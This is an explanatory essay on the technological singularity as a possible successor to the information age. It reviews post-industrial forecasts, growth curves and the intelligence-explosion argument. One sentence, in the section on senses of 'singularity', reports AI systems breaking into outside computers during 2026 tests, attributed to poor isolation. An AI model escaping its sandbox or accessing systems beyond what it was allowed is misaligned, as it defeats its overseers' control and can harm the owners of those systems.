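# The technological singularity as a successor to the information age

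## What the information age and the singularity are

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change becomes too fast or too deep for people to follow or predict. In most versions, artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn to design better ones, each generation helps to build the next, and human researchers fall behind. The idea dates from the 1950s and 1960s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the term in the 1980s and 1990s, and in 2026 several heads of AI companies said that the singularity had begun.

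If they are right, the information age is ending. This period began around the 1970s, as computing and the handling of information became central to rich economies. Many people in those economies earn their living from knowledge work, and machines that did this work better and more cheaply would remove the basis of the period. The singularity is therefore also a claim about history, that a new age will follow those of farming, industry and information. Judging that claim requires terms from both sociology and writing about AI, which do not match neatly.

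### Farming, industry, information

In 1978 Marc Porat, an American who studied the information economy, divided civilisation into an Agricultural, an Industrial and an Information Age. Farming replaced hunting and gathering as the way most people lived. Factories and fossil fuel then replaced farming at the centre of the richer economies, and services and computing replaced the factory in the later twentieth century.

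The terms "post-industrial society" and "information age" overlap as names for the latest stage. In a post-industrial society, most work and wealth come from services and knowledge rather than manufacturing. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who is associated with the term, looked at how many people produce services and information instead of tangible goods. "Information age" emphasizes technology. Knowledge industries can make up a large share of an economy even without widespread computing. The economist Fritz Machlup attributed 29% of American output in the late 1950s to industries such as education, research and the mass media, when few offices had a computer.

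Historians and sociologists drew up these stages as classifications, and nobody has observed a law that produces them. Some writers start the information age with the transistor in 1947, while the sociologist Manuel Castells starts it in the 1970s. Frank Webster, another sociologist, counted technological, economic, occupational, spatial and cultural criteria for an information society, and a country can meet one of these decades before another. New stages also do not abolish old ones. Castells noted that Germany and Japan adopted information technology in their manufacturing and kept manufacturing. Three stages are very few to extrapolate from, and they give no reason to think that a fourth must come, let alone that it will come faster than the third.

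### Three senses of "singularity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained on its blog in 2007 that people were combining three different theses about the singularity into one. For each thesis, he distinguished a modest core claim from a much stronger one.

The first is the *intelligence explosion*, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that produces minds smarter than any human creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits. If each improvement led to only 0.9 of another, the chain would add up to ten improvements and stop.

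*Accelerating change* is a thesis about technology in general. Technology feeds on itself, so change is faster now than it was five hundred years ago, and people who extrapolate in straight lines underestimate what is coming. The strong claim adds that the curves are smooth enough to date future inventions. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, put the doubling time of the rate of progress at a decade and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. (That figure works if one counts every decade at the speed it reaches at its end. Letting the speed rise evenly gives nearer 15,000.)

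In the third sense, which is Vinge's, the singularity is a *horizon* beyond which prediction fails. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded" because something smarter than people has started to drive events. In the strong form, one would have to be as intelligent as the new minds to know what they will do. The speed of progress is secondary in this sense. The mathematician John von Neumann had talked in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity", but to Vinge he seemed to mean ordinary progress, which Vinge considered a different thing. Without superhuman minds, Vinge expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

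Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099. The strong horizon claim rules out any such forecast, while the strong explosion claim implies that progress will have departed from the old curve long before then. Kurzweil rejects the horizon claim because he holds that people today can reason well enough to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity.

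Evidence for one sense of "singularity" therefore need not support the others. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century by the computing speed that $1,000 bought, and found that it doubled every three years before 1950 and every year by 2001. Taken at face value, this is good evidence that computing accelerated, but it is hardly evidence of a loop in which machines design machines, since people led the design work throughout. Evidence for the loop would have to show that AI systems contribute to their successors and that each contribution makes the next one larger. Such a loop could start even if the rest of technology were not advancing.

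The singularity can also mean a horizon beyond which forecasts fail. For Vinge, one superhuman system would be enough to create that horizon, even if the system never improved itself. Forecasts also fail for ordinary reasons, so a year full of surprises is weak evidence that the singularity has arrived. In the summer of 2026, Elon Musk supported his claim that it had arrived by pointing to AI systems that had broken into outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, attributed one such break-in to the testers' failure to isolate the system properly.

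Other announcements in 2026 also mix the senses. "We're now, like, in the singularity," said Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on a podcast released on 25 July. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI could now improve itself, which is the explosion sense. But Shivam pointed out in *AI singularity explained* that Altman had been more careful in print. In a June 2025 essay, Altman wrote of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement (using AI to improve AI, repeated over successive systems) and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code without human involvement.

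Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity was here. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, first explained the term as AI speeding up science until people struggle to keep up, which is the acceleration sense, and then quoted Vinge on discarded models, which is the horizon sense. His examples, including mathematical proofs, drug candidates and laboratory equipment that AI operates remotely, mostly concern acceleration. Clark and Altman both help run companies that sell AI.

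The critics have the same trouble. Shivam quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's reply to Altman: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." He is right about two of the senses, but in the accelerating-change sense, rapid progress is more or less what the singularity is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses the event horizon without noticing. On that reading, nobody living through the singularity could confirm or refute the announcements. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports both this comparison and a complaint by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that none of the chief executives had defined the word.

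Agreeing on a definition would help but would not end the dispute. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes two South African experts who accepted the same test but reached different conclusions.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The senses also require different growth curves. *Linear* growth adds the same amount in each period. *Exponential* growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so the percentage rate stays constant. In *hyperbolic* growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so strongly that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In the simplest case, the rate is proportional to the size. For example, something that grows at 1% a year when its size is 1 grows at 2% when its size is 2 and at 10% when its size is 10. If it starts at size 1, its size after *t* years is 100/(100 − *t*).

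The table sets this curve beside a linear and an exponential one. All three start at 1 and reach 2 after fifty years.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 80 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 90 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 99 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 100 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 200 | 5 | 16 | – |

For the first half-century the hyperbolic curve is the lowest of the three, and an observer with slightly noisy data could not tell them apart. Its first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12.5, and so on. These times add up to 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic trend in real data must break before the date when it would reach infinity, but the trend doesn't show how it will break.

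In mathematics, a singularity is this kind of point. Kurzweil explains the term as the result of dividing a constant by a number that gets closer and closer to zero, which is how the last column works. His own singularity is the "nearly vertical phase" of an exponential curve, which he concedes is not a mathematical singularity because his growth rates stay finite. But an exponential curve has no such phase. Every stretch of it looks like every other after a change of scale, and where it appears steep depends on where the graph's axis ends. He also claims that the exponential rate is itself rising exponentially, which would make the curve much steeper but still finite at every date.

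An intelligence explosion does not have to follow any of these curves. It could be a short, rapid surge that levels off at some physical limit far above human ability. A few writers use "explosion" to mean literally infinite growth in finite time, which is a much stronger claim.

### Transformative AI and superintelligence

Because "singularity" has so many associations, some writers prefer the term "transformative AI", which refers only to effects. It means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the definition for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and then tried to make it more precise. AI would probably qualify if it could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It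 would also probably qualify if it could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the work that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages as of 2016. The third possibility is an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives the transition.

A system that sped up a few important sciences could count as transformative AI even if it did not resemble a person and was poor at everything else. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, admitted that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions then in use and finds them all somewhat ambiguous, because it is unclear what would count as a radical change in welfare, wealth or power.

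A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The term refers to the AI's ability, whatever its effects. Bostrom's early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect far superior to the most gifted people in almost every area, from original scientific work to good sense and dealing with others, and leaves open how anyone would build it. Vinge also distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-level mind that runs very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a better kind of mind. Many later discussions skip this distinction. He doubted that weak superhumanity amounts to strong superhumanity, since a dog's mind that ran for a thousand years would probably not arrive at one human insight.

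AI can be transformative without being superintelligent, or the reverse. AI with only human-level ability would be transformative if it took over most paid work. A superintelligence might change very little if its makers never let it out of the laboratory.

### Four tests of a successor stage

There is no standard list of criteria for a new stage of society. The four working tests used here are based on what farming and industry changed. They deliberately don't mention AI, so that they can be applied to any candidate.

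1. **A new main source of wealth.** Land gave way to factories and fuel. One common definition of an information society asks for more than half of national output to come from the information economy.
2. **A change in what most people do all day.** This is Bell's kind of measure, and the easiest to check.
3. **A lasting change in the growth rate.** A boom of ten years is not enough, and neither is a higher level of income that growth reaches at the old pace.
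4. **A change in who holds power.** Industry moved power from landowners towards the owners of factories, and towards states that could arm themselves from those factories. There is no good unit for this, so verdicts will stay partly a matter of judgement.

A singularity in one of the three senses would not necessarily meet the four tests. An intelligence explosion confined to a few data centres would at first meet none of them. Cheap, capable AI that did most office work could meet all four without an intelligence explosion.

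The information age does well on the second test in rich countries, and on the first if one counts generously. It may fail the third, a lasting rise in the growth rate. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated that the world's capacity to compute on general-purpose machines grew by about 60% a year between 1986 and 2007, and no economy grew at anything like that rate. Even Clark, in the speech that announced the singularity, granted that for half a century research productivity has fallen in most countries while the number of researchers has grown rapidly. Adding researchers who each achieve less can keep growth going, but it doesn't look like a lasting rise in the growth rate. Clark's remark is a single sentence in a lecture and can't replace the growth records, but it is notable because he expects AI to reverse the trend.

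Karnofsky named only two epochal events in the last ten thousand years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If the information age fails the third test, it looks more like a late phase of industrial society than a separate stage, and a singularity that passed all four tests would be the third such event in history rather than the fourth.

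## What post-industrial forecasters predicted and what happened

The idea that an information age had begun, or was about to, came largely from a handful of books published between 1962 and 1980. In them, economists, sociologists and professional futurists described in some detail what people in the new society would do for a living, how long and where they would work, and who would be in charge. Most of their dates have now passed, so comparing their forecasts with what happened can show how well people in the middle of such a change could tell where it was going.

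### Counting the knowledge economy

Machlup and Porat supplied many of the early figures, though they set out more to measure than to forecast. Machlup's estimate of 29% of American output comes from *The Production and Distribution of Knowledge in the United States* (1962). Godin quotes both men on their motives in *The Information Economy* (2008). Machlup thought economists would want to know the size of anything to which society devotes so many resources, while Porat admitted to "an almost irresistible urge to measure" the growth of a newly discovered phenomenon.

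Porat's *The Information Economy* (1977), a report for the US Department of Commerce, also counted the information work that firms do for their own use, such as a steelmaker's accounts, which made the total much larger. Apte and Nath's *Size, structure and growth of the US information economy* (2007) puts that total at about 46% of American output in 1967, 56% in 1992 and 63% in 1997.

The management writer Peter Drucker, who popularised the term "knowledge worker", expected in *The Age of Discontinuity* (1969) that the knowledge industries would produce half of American output by the late 1970s. Michael Rubin and Mary Huber, who continued Machlup's series, put the share at only about 34% for 1980. But by Porat's broader definition, it was already almost half before Drucker's book came out. In *Information Technology and the United States Economy*, Jonscher wrote that such studies generally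 found a share of about half, but warned that the exact figure depends on the definition.

Some of the definitions are odd. Porat sorted 422 occupations into information work and everything else. Aoyama and Castells (2002), in *An empirical assessment of the informational society*, note that he counted doctors' private offices under information but excluded the same services in hospitals. Drucker's forecast is easier to defend as a claim about workers. By one count, information workers rose from 42% of the American workforce in 1960 to 53% in 1980.

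### Bell's five dimensions

Bell's *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973) is the best-known of these books. It described the new society along five dimensions:

- **Economic sector:** the economy moves from producing goods to providing services.
- **Occupations:** professional and technical workers become the leading group.
- **Axial principle:** theoretical knowledge becomes the main source of innovation and policy, the axis around which the rest turns.
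- **Future orientation:** society assesses new technologies in advance and steers their growth.
- **Decision-making:** an "intellectual technology" of models, simulations and algorithms takes over from intuition.

The move to services happened in every large rich economy. Bell expected American manufacturing to employ about 22 million people in 1980, or 22% of the labour force, and that year's official household survey found almost exactly that. In a 1999 foreword, excerpted in New Learning Online's *Daniel Bell on the Post-Industrial Society*, he reported that manufacturing's share of the labour force had fallen from 26% to nearly 15% in twenty-five years.

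Aoyama and Castells compared the seven largest market economies, four of which are shown in the table. The first two columns are shares of employment outside farming, and the last is a share of all jobs.

| Country | Services, about 1970 → 2000 | Information handling, about 1970 → 2000 | Managers, professionals and technicians, 1970s → about 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% → 78% | 39% → 51% | 25% → 33% |
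| United Kingdom | 52% → 79% | 33% → 57% | 15% → 38% |
| Germany | 49% → 66% | 28% → 48% | 22% → 27% |
| Japan | 58% → 69% | 27% → 37% | 8% → 17% |

All the numbers rise, but two of the columns need careful reading. "Information handling" here means every non-farm job outside mining, construction, manufacturing, transport and trade, so it includes hairdressing. A slightly stricter definition would push the American figure of 51% below half. Part of Britain's large increase in the last column may come from a switch between the census and a labour survey after 1981. Castells was also testing his own theory, which the article openly aims to support.

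Professional work was growing long before Bell wrote. According to the encyclopaedia article *Postindustrial Society*, professionals made up 4.3% of American workers in 1900, 10.8% in 1960 and 17.6% in 1995. Bell was extending an old trend, which is a reasonable way to forecast, but the trend's continuation is not evidence of a break in the 1970s.

The same article attributes the trend to changes in spending and technology. As people grow richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food and basic manufactured goods, and more on health, education and other services. Machines also save labour more easily in farming and manufacturing than in services. In health care, a new technology often creates jobs, because somebody has to provide the new treatment. Services therefore took in the workers whom farms and factories no longer needed, in large part because machines could not do service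 work.

Bell cared most about theoretical knowledge. In *Welcome to the post-industrial society*, Bell (1976) contrasted innovation based on codified theory with the "random" inventions of people like Edison and Alexander Graham Bell, who were skilled with equipment. His example of theory-based innovation was the laser, which grew out of Einstein's physics. The number of American scientists and engineers rose from 263,000 in 1939 to 1,475,000 in 1964. AEI's *The arrival of post industrial society* remarks that people now take the link between science and growth for granted, which is a kind of success for Bell. But the sociologist Krishan Kumar objected that more scientists and more research spending may be only loosely connected to more useful theory.

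The predicted intellectual technology also arrived, and it spread far beyond the planning offices of 1973. Attempts to steer technology in advance were less successful. The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995.

### Experts, owners and inequality

Many readers thought Bell was predicting rule by experts. *On Post-Human Society*, a review in Dissent, took him to mean that trained people would replace owners as decision-makers and that society would stop being capitalist. The sociologist Lewis Coser (1974) mocked the claim that universities now decided people's class position as "professorial hubris".

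In a 1974 letter to the New York Review of Books, Bell protested that he had argued nearly the opposite. He expected politicians to rule, not scientists or technocrats. He also distinguished stages in the ownership of property (feudalism, capitalism and socialism) from stages in technique (pre-industrial, industrial and post-industrial). A post-industrial society could be capitalist or collectivist, so it did not "succeed" capitalism. The historian Christopher Lasch, whose review had provoked the letter, replied that Bell was scaling back his claims in response to criticism, and that a book with such limited aims would not have attracted much attention.

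The limited predictions proved more accurate than the grand ones. Education became a more important route to a good job. But Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, two critics of post-industrial theory, observed in 1987 that experts mostly still worked inside corporate bureaucracies, and political power did not pass to them. Some engineers became enormously rich and influential in the following decades, but mainly through a familiar source of power, owning large parts of companies.

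Theorists disagreed about inequality. *The Proletarianization of Work in American Capitalism* contrasts the post-industrial view, that work requires ever more knowledge and responsibility, with the opposing view that capitalism reduces the skill work requires. Even some post-industrial writers feared a mass of badly paid service jobs, but Aoyama and Castells found little sign of one. In most rich countries, well-paid service jobs grew faster than badly paid ones in the 1990s, and up to 1990 the top and bottom of the occupational ladder had not grown at the same time.

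Incomes in the United States nevertheless became more unequal. The share going to the richest fifth of households had been growing since 1967, and in the 1990s the top 5% gained most. By 1997 the richest fifth had nine times the income of the poorest fifth, while in Japan the ratio was 3.4 in 1993. Both countries were leading producers of computers and electronics. Aoyama and Castells conclude that the rise in inequality was not common to all seven economies, which makes it hard to infer a country's income distribution from its technology.

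### Homes, hours and Computopia

Alvin Toffler, a journalist and futurist, popularized the idea of the information society with *The Third Wave* (1980). Farming and industry were his first two waves. In the third, much office work and even some factory work would move to the "electronic cottage", a home with a computer and a telephone line, because moving information costs less than moving people. Toffler thought that if 10 to 20% of workers made this move within twenty or thirty years, cities, families and politics would change almost beyond recognition.

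US Census Bureau figures show that 2.3% of American workers worked mainly at home in 1980, down from 7% in 1960, when many of them were farmers. By 2019, when most homes had fast internet connections, the share had risen only to 5.7%. The Covid-19 pandemic pushed it to 17.9% in 2021, and it was still 13.8% in 2023. Toffler was right about what the technology would allow but wrong about the date by a decade or more, because employers and habits held the change back until the pandemic forced it. Although the share is now within the range he predicted, city centres remain recognisable, with emptier offices.

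Toffler also predicted the rise of the "prosumer", who produces what he or she consumes. Self-service checkouts, Wikipedia and home-made videos all fit the prediction. He expected this unpaid production to reduce the role of the market, but companies have proved good at making money from it, for instance by selling advertising next to videos that users make for free.

Shorter working hours were among the most common predictions of the period. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute described a leisure-oriented society with a four-day week and thirteen weeks of holiday, or about 1,100 working hours a year. In 2000, the average American worker worked more than 1,800 hours. Even in Germany, which has some of the shortest hours in the rich world, the figure is above 1,300. Output per person grew considerably, but people took most of the gain as income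 and consumption.

The Japanese sociologist Yoneji Masuda made the most ambitious predictions. In *The Information Society as Post-Industrial Society* (1980), he argued that the computer would matter more than the steam engine because it replaces and amplifies mental work, while the steam engine did the same for physical work. He expected computers to take over existing work first, then make possible work that people could never have done, and finally transform social and economic systems. He believed this would lead to "Computopia", in which a global information network would create a global consciousness, end clashes of culture and interest, and bring world peace.

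The predicted network now exists as the internet, which about 5.5 billion people, 68% of the world's population, used in 2024. In low-income countries, only 27% of people did. Nothing like the predicted shared consciousness followed. Masuda's first two phases hold up well, but they were claims about what computers could do, while the third depended on what people would want to do with them.

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

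Most of these verdicts are somewhat subjective, since nobody wrote the forecasts to be scored. Kahn and Wiener came closest to doing so when they listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the twentieth century.

Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked a panel of experts to judge the list. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the method. Eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale: "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction that had come true, "Okay" for a good one that had come true, then "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". Albright averaged the ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if its average was 2 ("Okay") or better.

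About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated were human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and inexpensive missile defence.

Albright divided the forecasts into nine fields, and accuracy varied widely between them. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, but no more than half were correct in any of the other eight fields, which included transport, materials, health and aerospace. Albright attributes the steady trend in computing to a loop that still relies on human designers: falling costs make innovation cheaper, so more people can learn and contribute.

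The economist John Kay (1998) described the same split in *The future is not what it used to be*. He observed that anyone in 1966 who extended the past pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. Kay suspected that the extraordinary progress in electronics had misled people about the speed of change in general. The same suspicion applies to Kurzweil, whose best curve tracks computing power.

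An 80% success rate is still less impressive than it sounds. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same hundred items were. Pervasive business use of computers, for example, may have been easy to predict by then. Many items were also vague, and the judges differed greatly in how many they counted as correct.

Kahn and Wiener were also badly overconfident, even though their book insists that it does not try to predict any particular aspect of the future. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. This could mean only that they thought each item had a good chance, but Muehlhauser noticed a second list that implies more confidence. It contains 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, so their probabilities ranged from about 17% to 83%.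 If those items were less likely than the main hundred, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the hundred more than 83%, compared with an actual success rate of 45%.

### Computers everywhere except in the statistics

For a long time, the computer did not seem to make workers much more productive, as it should have if it was going to matter more than the steam engine. Output per hour in American business grew by nearly 3% a year in the quarter-century before 1973, but by only about half that from 1973 to 1995, while firms were filling their offices with computers. This mismatch became known as the productivity paradox. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He made the remark in a review of *Manufacturing Matters*, Cohen and Zysman's attack on the idea of a post-industrial economy.

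The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, yet by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s.

The delay came from the way factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Owners had to arrange the machines around the shafts, often on several floors, and when the engine ran, all the shafts turned. The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger savings came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work and switch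 off the ones they were not using. But this required new buildings, and few owners would tear down a factory that still worked. David suggested that firms had similarly bought computers without reorganizing their work around them.

He seemed to be right. From about 1995 to 2004, American productivity growth returned to nearly 3% a year, first in the industries that made computers and then in industries that had reorganised around them, such as retailing. After 2004 it fell back to roughly its old rate, even though smartphones and cloud computing were still to come. The faster growth from computers had lasted about nine years, much less than the forty years electrification took to raise productivity.

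The revival was also mostly American. Aoyama and Castells report that growth in output per worker in the United States rose from 1.2% a year in 1990–95 to 2.1% in 1995–98. Over the same period, it fell in four of the other six economies and did not rise in the other two. Official statistics undercount free and improved products, which may explain part of the paradox, but the undercount would have to be very large to hide an industrial revolution. A nine-year rise in one country does not meet the test of a lasting change in the growth rate.

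David's comparison is good history but risky to use for forecasting. It explains why gains may come late but gives no estimate of how late, so a believer in any technology can use it to excuse any number of disappointing years.

### A new society or more of the old one?

From this mixed record, Frank Webster and Krishan Kumar drew the broader conclusion that the information society was a continuation of industrial capitalism. In *Theories of the Information Society* (1995), Webster objected to declaring a new kind of society because the number of computers, jobs or megabytes looked large. He argued that having more information or more office workers is a change in quantity, which does not by itself show that society runs on different principles.

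Kumar stressed that firms and governments adopted information technology for purposes they already had, such as controlling workers, reaching customers and waging war. Other critics added that services had always employed many people, that much white-collar growth came from clerical jobs, teaching and nursing, and that advanced services depend on manufacturing.

*Postindustrial Society* notes that the post-industrial theorists had often already conceded these points, and that critics accepted the growth of formal knowledge, information processing and services. The theory's defenders can also fairly reply that a society in which most people work in offices, hospitals and schools differs from one in which most work in fields and factories, whoever owns the workplaces. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Daniel Bell Keeps Getting It Right* approvingly quotes Bell's description of work in the new society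 as a "game between persons", which fits the daily life of a nurse or a manager quite well. Communication changed at least as much. In 1973 few people could send a document across the world in a second, and now most adults carry a device that can.

The two sides disagree more about what counts as a new society than about the facts. The post-industrial writers were mostly right about changes in occupations, which are one of the four tests of a successor stage. The continuity critique is strongest on power, and the productivity figures support it on growth. Even Aoyama and Castells, who believe in the informational society, write that the shift to it is not the historical equivalent of the shift from farming to industry.

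### What this record can tell about the next forecast

The best forecasts, such as those of service employment, professional work and cheap computing, extended measured trends that already had a cause. Forecasters did much worse when they inferred what a society would be like from the machines it would use, as with the electronic cottage, the four-day week and Computopia. Employers, governments and households decide how and when to use a machine, within the limits of its abilities.

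Marx and Engels are an older example of the same pattern. When they described industrial capitalism in the middle of the nineteenth century, most British workers were still in farming, domestic service or the old crafts. Their picture of a society of factories, cities and machines was surprisingly accurate, but the revolution they expected from industrial workers did not happen in Britain. Forecasters can therefore recognise a new stage early, even from a small part of the economy, and still be wrong about who will rule it.

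None of the post-industrial writers based a forecast on machines taking over research from people, so their failures are not evidence against an intelligence explosion. Their successes do not support one either. Services grew because machines could not easily do them, and a singularity requires machines that can. If AI did most service work cheaply, the reason Bell's best forecast came true would no longer hold, and the trend would not be a guide to what people did next. A later section covers the dated forecasts of the singularity itself, which are a more direct test.

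The record is more relevant to what would happen after AI became capable. A forecast that society will transform within a few years of a technical breakthrough is the same kind of claim as Toffler's, and the change it predicts faces the same obstacles of old buildings, old contracts and managers who want their staff on site. Believers in a singularity can answer that a sufficiently capable AI would redesign the factory itself, which no dynamo or office computer could do. That would remove one cause of delay, but it would not by itself persuade the owner to tear down a building that still works.

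## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its critics

The post-industrial writers assumed that people would continue to do the research. I. J. Good dropped that assumption at about the same time, and the case for an intelligence explosion still rests on a few sentences he wrote. Philosophers have since developed those sentences into a formal argument. The most useful criticism of that argument concerns growth, in particular whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

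### Good's argument and its missing step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and declined to guess what principles they would use. The reasoning has three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
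3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.

Good concluded from this that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

The third step needs a further reason, since a machine that is better than people at design might still be unable to improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied one in *The Singularity* (2010). Such a machine can design a better machine than any that people can design, so if people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.

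But a "better" machine could be only slightly better, and it could take ten times as long to build as its predecessor. Good's argument for an explosion assumes that each improvement doesn't make the next one much harder, but he neither stated this assumption nor argued for it.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then, for slightly more money, one with that of a baby Newton. People would teach this last machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive" development he meant development far faster than any science had ever seen, but still finite. He considered that machine intelligence might have an upper limit, but bet that it did not. In a note at the end of the essay, the editor objected that some scientific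 problems might be so hard that even an excellent AI would make slow progress.

### From Vinge to Chalmers

Vinge added a claim about speed to the argument in 1993. He expected progress to be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drove it, and he saw no reason why that progress should not include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this with evolution, in which animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, while people can solve problems faster by modelling the world in their heads. The comparison shows that a new kind of mind can speed up progress once, but not that the speed-up will repeat with every generation. Vinge also listed routes to superhuman intelligence that don't begin with a stand-alone AI, such as computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers,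 and biological improvement of the human intellect.

Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form. He called a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
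3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

"Soon" means within decades. Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". He used "defeaters" to mean anything, such as a war or a ban, that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. Whether the second premise holds depends on how AI is first created. Engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm after it first works, but copying a brain more exactly would not make it more intelligent. If brain emulation came first, its makers would need another method to produce greater intelligence.

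The third premise is Good's explosion. If the first AI+ exceeds its creator by some margin, and each system builds a successor that exceeds it by at least the same margin, enough repetitions will produce superintelligence. This works only if an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this assumption, which Good needed but did not state, the *proportionality thesis*. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called much the same issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment."

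Chalmers thought an opponent's best chance was to attack this thesis. A journal later published 26 commentaries on his article, and he was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the thesis.

His own evidence for the thesis is that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, determined whether someone designed a computer or nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad added that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms are sound, and they leave the thesis with little support beyond its plausibility.

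Chalmers needs only a weaker thesis, however. It has to hold for one type of system and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, not for all possible systems or forever.

### One chain of successors, four outcomes

Much depends on this, as the example in the table shows. The first system in the chain has an intelligence of 1, assuming such a scale makes sense, and its first successor is 10% more intelligent. Superintelligence begins at 100 times the starting level, a multiple Chalmers used as an illustration.

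| Each gain compared with the last | First three gains | After 10 generations | After 20 generations | Generations needed to reach 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth larger | 10%, 11%, 12.1% | 4.4 | 134 | 20 | none |
| The same | 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.6 | 6.7 | 49 | none |
| 2% smaller | 10%, 9.8%, 9.6% | 2.4 | 4.9 | 144 | about 130 |
| Half as large | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 1.2 | 1.2 | never | about 1.2 |

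The four chains differ only in the size of their gains. In all of them, AI exists, every system designs a better successor and nobody interferes. Chalmers himself gave the halving gains as an example of how the proportionality thesis might fail. Every machine in that chain is better than its maker, as Good's third step requires, but the total improvement across the chain is about 21%.

The chain whose gains shrink by 2% is a problem for both sides, because the proportionality thesis is false there and growth eventually stops, but only after the chain produces a superintelligence. If each gain were instead 10% smaller than the last, the chain would stop at about 2.7 times its starting level. Evidence of diminishing returns is therefore not enough to settle the dispute, because the outcome depends on how quickly they diminish. Early results would not help much either, since after ten generations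 the chain with constant gains is at 2.6 and the one whose gains shrink by 2% is at 2.4.

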